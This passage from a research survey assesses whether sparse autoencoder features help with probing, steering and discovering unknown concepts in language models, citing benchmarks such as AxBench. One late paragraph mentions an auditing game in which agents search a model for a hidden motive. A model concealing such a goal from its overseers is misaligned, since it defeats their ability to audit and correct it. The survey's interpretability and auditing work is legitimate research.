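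A steering result can also fit more than one explanation. If strengthening a feature makes a model refuse more often, the feature might detect harmful requests, or it might only make the model more likely to begin with an apology. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to work out, before they intervene, what each explanation predicts will change and what it predicts will stay the same. Here, researchers could strengthen the feature while the model judges whether requests are harmful and answers only "yes" or "no". A feature that detects harm should produce more "yes" answers, while one that only produces apologies should leave the judgements unchanged.

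## Do the units help with practical tasks?

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with explanation scores by testing the units on practical tasks. If dictionary features match the concepts a network uses, they should help people detect a concept in a model's activations, change what the model writes, or discover something new. A fair test also includes a simpler method for comparison, because dictionaries take a lot of compute to train and the alternatives often take little.

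### Detecting a concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they ran the text through Gemma 2 9B, took the last token's activations from one layer, and trained probes to predict the answer from them. The main baseline, logistic regression, gives a weight to every coordinate of the activations. The dictionary probe picks the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, and gives weights only to those.

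The dictionary can't add information, because its features are calculated from the same activations. Its possible advantage is that it limits what the probe can learn. With only 20 examples and thousands of coordinates, logistic regression can fit the examples in countless ways, many of which would fail on new text. If one feature already represents the concept, a probe that uses only a few features has less room to go wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected dictionaries to help most under difficult conditions, and tried four:

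- as few as two training examples
- classes so unbalanced that one made up only 5 percent of the examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts that differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language (eight tasks)

For the first two conditions and for ordinary conditions, they asked whether adding dictionary probes would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. The researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and is then judged on test data. Suppose a dictionary probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.88, while logistic regression, the best standard method on validation data, has 0.91 and 0.90. The researcher would pick the dictionary probe, so adding it would lower the test AUC by 0.02.

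Under ordinary conditions, the researcher would have picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Dictionary probes also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation data is a poor guide when labels are wrong or texts have been changed, so for those cases the team compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average. Newer types of dictionary did not help significantly. On other standard benchmarks, thresholded neurons have matched dictionaries.

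An earlier study by Bricken and others slightly favoured dictionaries, but its probes read every token, not just the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used every token on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which dictionary probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent after they improved how the baseline combined tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

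The features' loss to logistic regression under ordinary conditions is only weak evidence that they don't belong to the network, because with enough examples logistic regression can find a useful direction whatever the network's units are. The result for scarce data is stronger evidence against them, although picking 16 features out of more than 100,000 is unreliable with so few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect set of features might give probes only a small advantage.

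A feature can be a good detector even if its label is inaccurate. One feature, labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but someone searching the labels for Italy would not have found it. Another, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The feature detects the English phrase well, but its label is too broad. If Gemma represents living rooms the same way in both languages and no feature captures this, that would also be a flaw in the dictionary.

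### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering. Its concepts came from the automated labels of published dictionaries, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The detection test included difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense.

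In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The table gives averages over the four layers.

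| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
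| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In detection, most of the dictionary's shortfall came from how the feature was chosen. When the feature was chosen by its label, the dictionary scored 0.247 below the best method. Choosing it with the training examples closed 0.222 of that gap. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the improved result is not very impressive, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing a feature this way also requires labelled examples, which dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

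The better detectors did not steer any better. The linear probe had almost the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table, so this mismatch isn't limited to dictionaries. A direction can separate two kinds of text even if later layers don't use it to predict the next word.

ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction per concept, and it did more than three times as well as the dictionary features. A single direction can therefore steer fairly well if researchers train it for that purpose. But prompting still did much better, especially in the 9B model, so some of the dictionary's shortfall comes from steering with a single direction. Stronger steering also made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction. Prompting has an unusual advantage, though, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

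### Choosing features by their effects

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues chose features by their labels or by how well they detected a concept, and neither method measures what a feature does to the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. They apply the logit lens to each feature's direction to find the 20 tokens it most promotes. A feature has a high input score if those tokens are also the ones that activate it.

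The output score measures the effect of strengthening the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Among the 20 tokens, the researchers take the one the model then ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The score is the increase in P over the model's ordinary run. If strengthening a feature raises the probability of "hair" from almost 0 to 0.8 and makes it the most likely token, the score is about 0.8.

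A feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. At moderate strength it had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". A feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features scored highly on both measures. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones.

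Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features, original *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Dictionary features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
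| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected features came close to the trained methods, and at layer 31 they beat ReFT-r1. Selection accounted for most of the gain at layer 20, but at layer 31 it added only 0.083, while repeating the experiment alone raised the score by 0.247. Arad and colleagues suggest that the repeat may have scored higher because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable.

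The comparison also favours the selected features because dropping a feature removes its concept from their average, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts, including those for which the dictionary had no useful output feature. The selection does not help someone who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They then discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

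With labels from several of the forums, the features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better, although the paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts. Tags tend to be simpler, and prompting scored higher with them too. But easier concepts can't fully explain the features' results, because the gap between features and prompting on the rating for including the concept mostly closed with the new labels.

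Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their selected features with random ones, using the original automated labels for both. The selected features still steered better, so the choice of features mattered as well as the labels. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, which seems to conflict with the finding that better detectors don't steer better. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags. Like Arad and colleagues, they provide good evidence that some features steer well, but not that a dictionary can steer towards any concept a user might want.

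The examples show that the judge also affects the result. When asked for "good evening" in French with an "alcohol" feature strengthened, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, for a score of 1.5. With an "ornithology" feature strengthened, it described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird, but the judge gave 0 for the concept, which made the overall score 0. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so the results for Gemma may not apply to other models and dictionaries.

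Other researchers have found better ways to choose features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and reports that this steers better than the output score in all three models it tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. Features whose directions are close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including the features that a dictionary has split a single concept into. If that works, the right unit for steering may be a small group of features.

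Failed steering is therefore evidence against the units only after a researcher has ruled out other causes. Suppose strengthening a feature labelled "birds" does not make a model write about birds. If a direction trained on examples about birds also fails at the same layer, the problem may be the intervention. If the trained direction and another feature in the dictionary both work, the researcher chose the wrong feature. If the original feature reliably makes the model write about aeroplanes, its label is wrong. The dictionary is the likely cause only if the trained direction works and no feature or small group of features does. *AxBench* tried at most two features for each concept at each layer, which is too few to reach that conclusion.

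### Discovering unknown concepts

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team responded to the results on detection and steering by announcing that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that this response was too pessimistic, because in both tasks the researcher names the concept in advance. Prompting or a probe can use that knowledge directly. A dictionary's advantage is that it lists many concepts that nobody had to think of.

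Their main example is a 2025 study by Movva and others, which looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many people engage with a news headline. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models, counting phrases, or using the embeddings without a dictionary. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Since Movva is an author of both papers, independent replication would strengthen the case.

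Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 headlines express surprise, that readers click on 6 percent of these and 4 percent of the rest, and that a feature is active on only 300 of the surprising ones. As a detector, it misses 70 percent of them. But if the 300 are typical, the click rate is 6 percent where the feature is active and about 4.1 percent elsewhere, so the pattern is still clear. The researcher can then have a language model mark every headline that expresses surprise and test the hypothesis without the feature. The researcher would probably notice a wrong label at this stage, because the concept it names would be unlikely to predict clicks.

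Researchers have also used dictionaries in this way to study language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe one study that compared two sizes of the model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another study looked at the human preferences that developers use to train models and found that raters often preferred toxic responses. Researchers studying how a model added 36 and 59 found a combination of features that few people would have thought to look for: one for a units digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50, which together led to 95.

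The first two findings are about the text and do not require the features to be units of any network. The account of addition does require this, because it is a claim about how the model reaches its answer, and it therefore needs support from interventions.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence against a sharp division between known and unknown concepts. In a dataset for telling human text from AI text, a punctuation feature had an AUC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature led them to labels that seemed wrong, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels checked. Dictionaries are supposed to be good at discoveries like these, but the team later found the same problems using logistic regression.

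That objection is fair against the claim that only a dictionary could have found these problems, but the team did find them with the dictionary first. A dictionary can also separate several patterns, whereas logistic regression gives one direction for the whole task. On the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar feature was more accurate than logistic regression, probably because a classifier with one feature has less capacity to learn the errors.

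Looking for a hidden motive in a model is also a search for an unknown concept, and the units' usefulness again depends on the available alternatives. In Anthropic's auditing game, natural language autoencoders helped agents only when the agents could not search the relevant training data. Agents also don't always use their tools well. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rarely steered the model.

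Nanda of Google DeepMind, senior author on the probing study, focuses on measurable progress in safety tasks. This approach is close to what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, one of six orientations in the field, and it allows the use of dictionaries where they prove helpful. In December 2025, Nanda and others published a study that used sparse autoencoders to analyze data, including to find differences between the outputs of several models.
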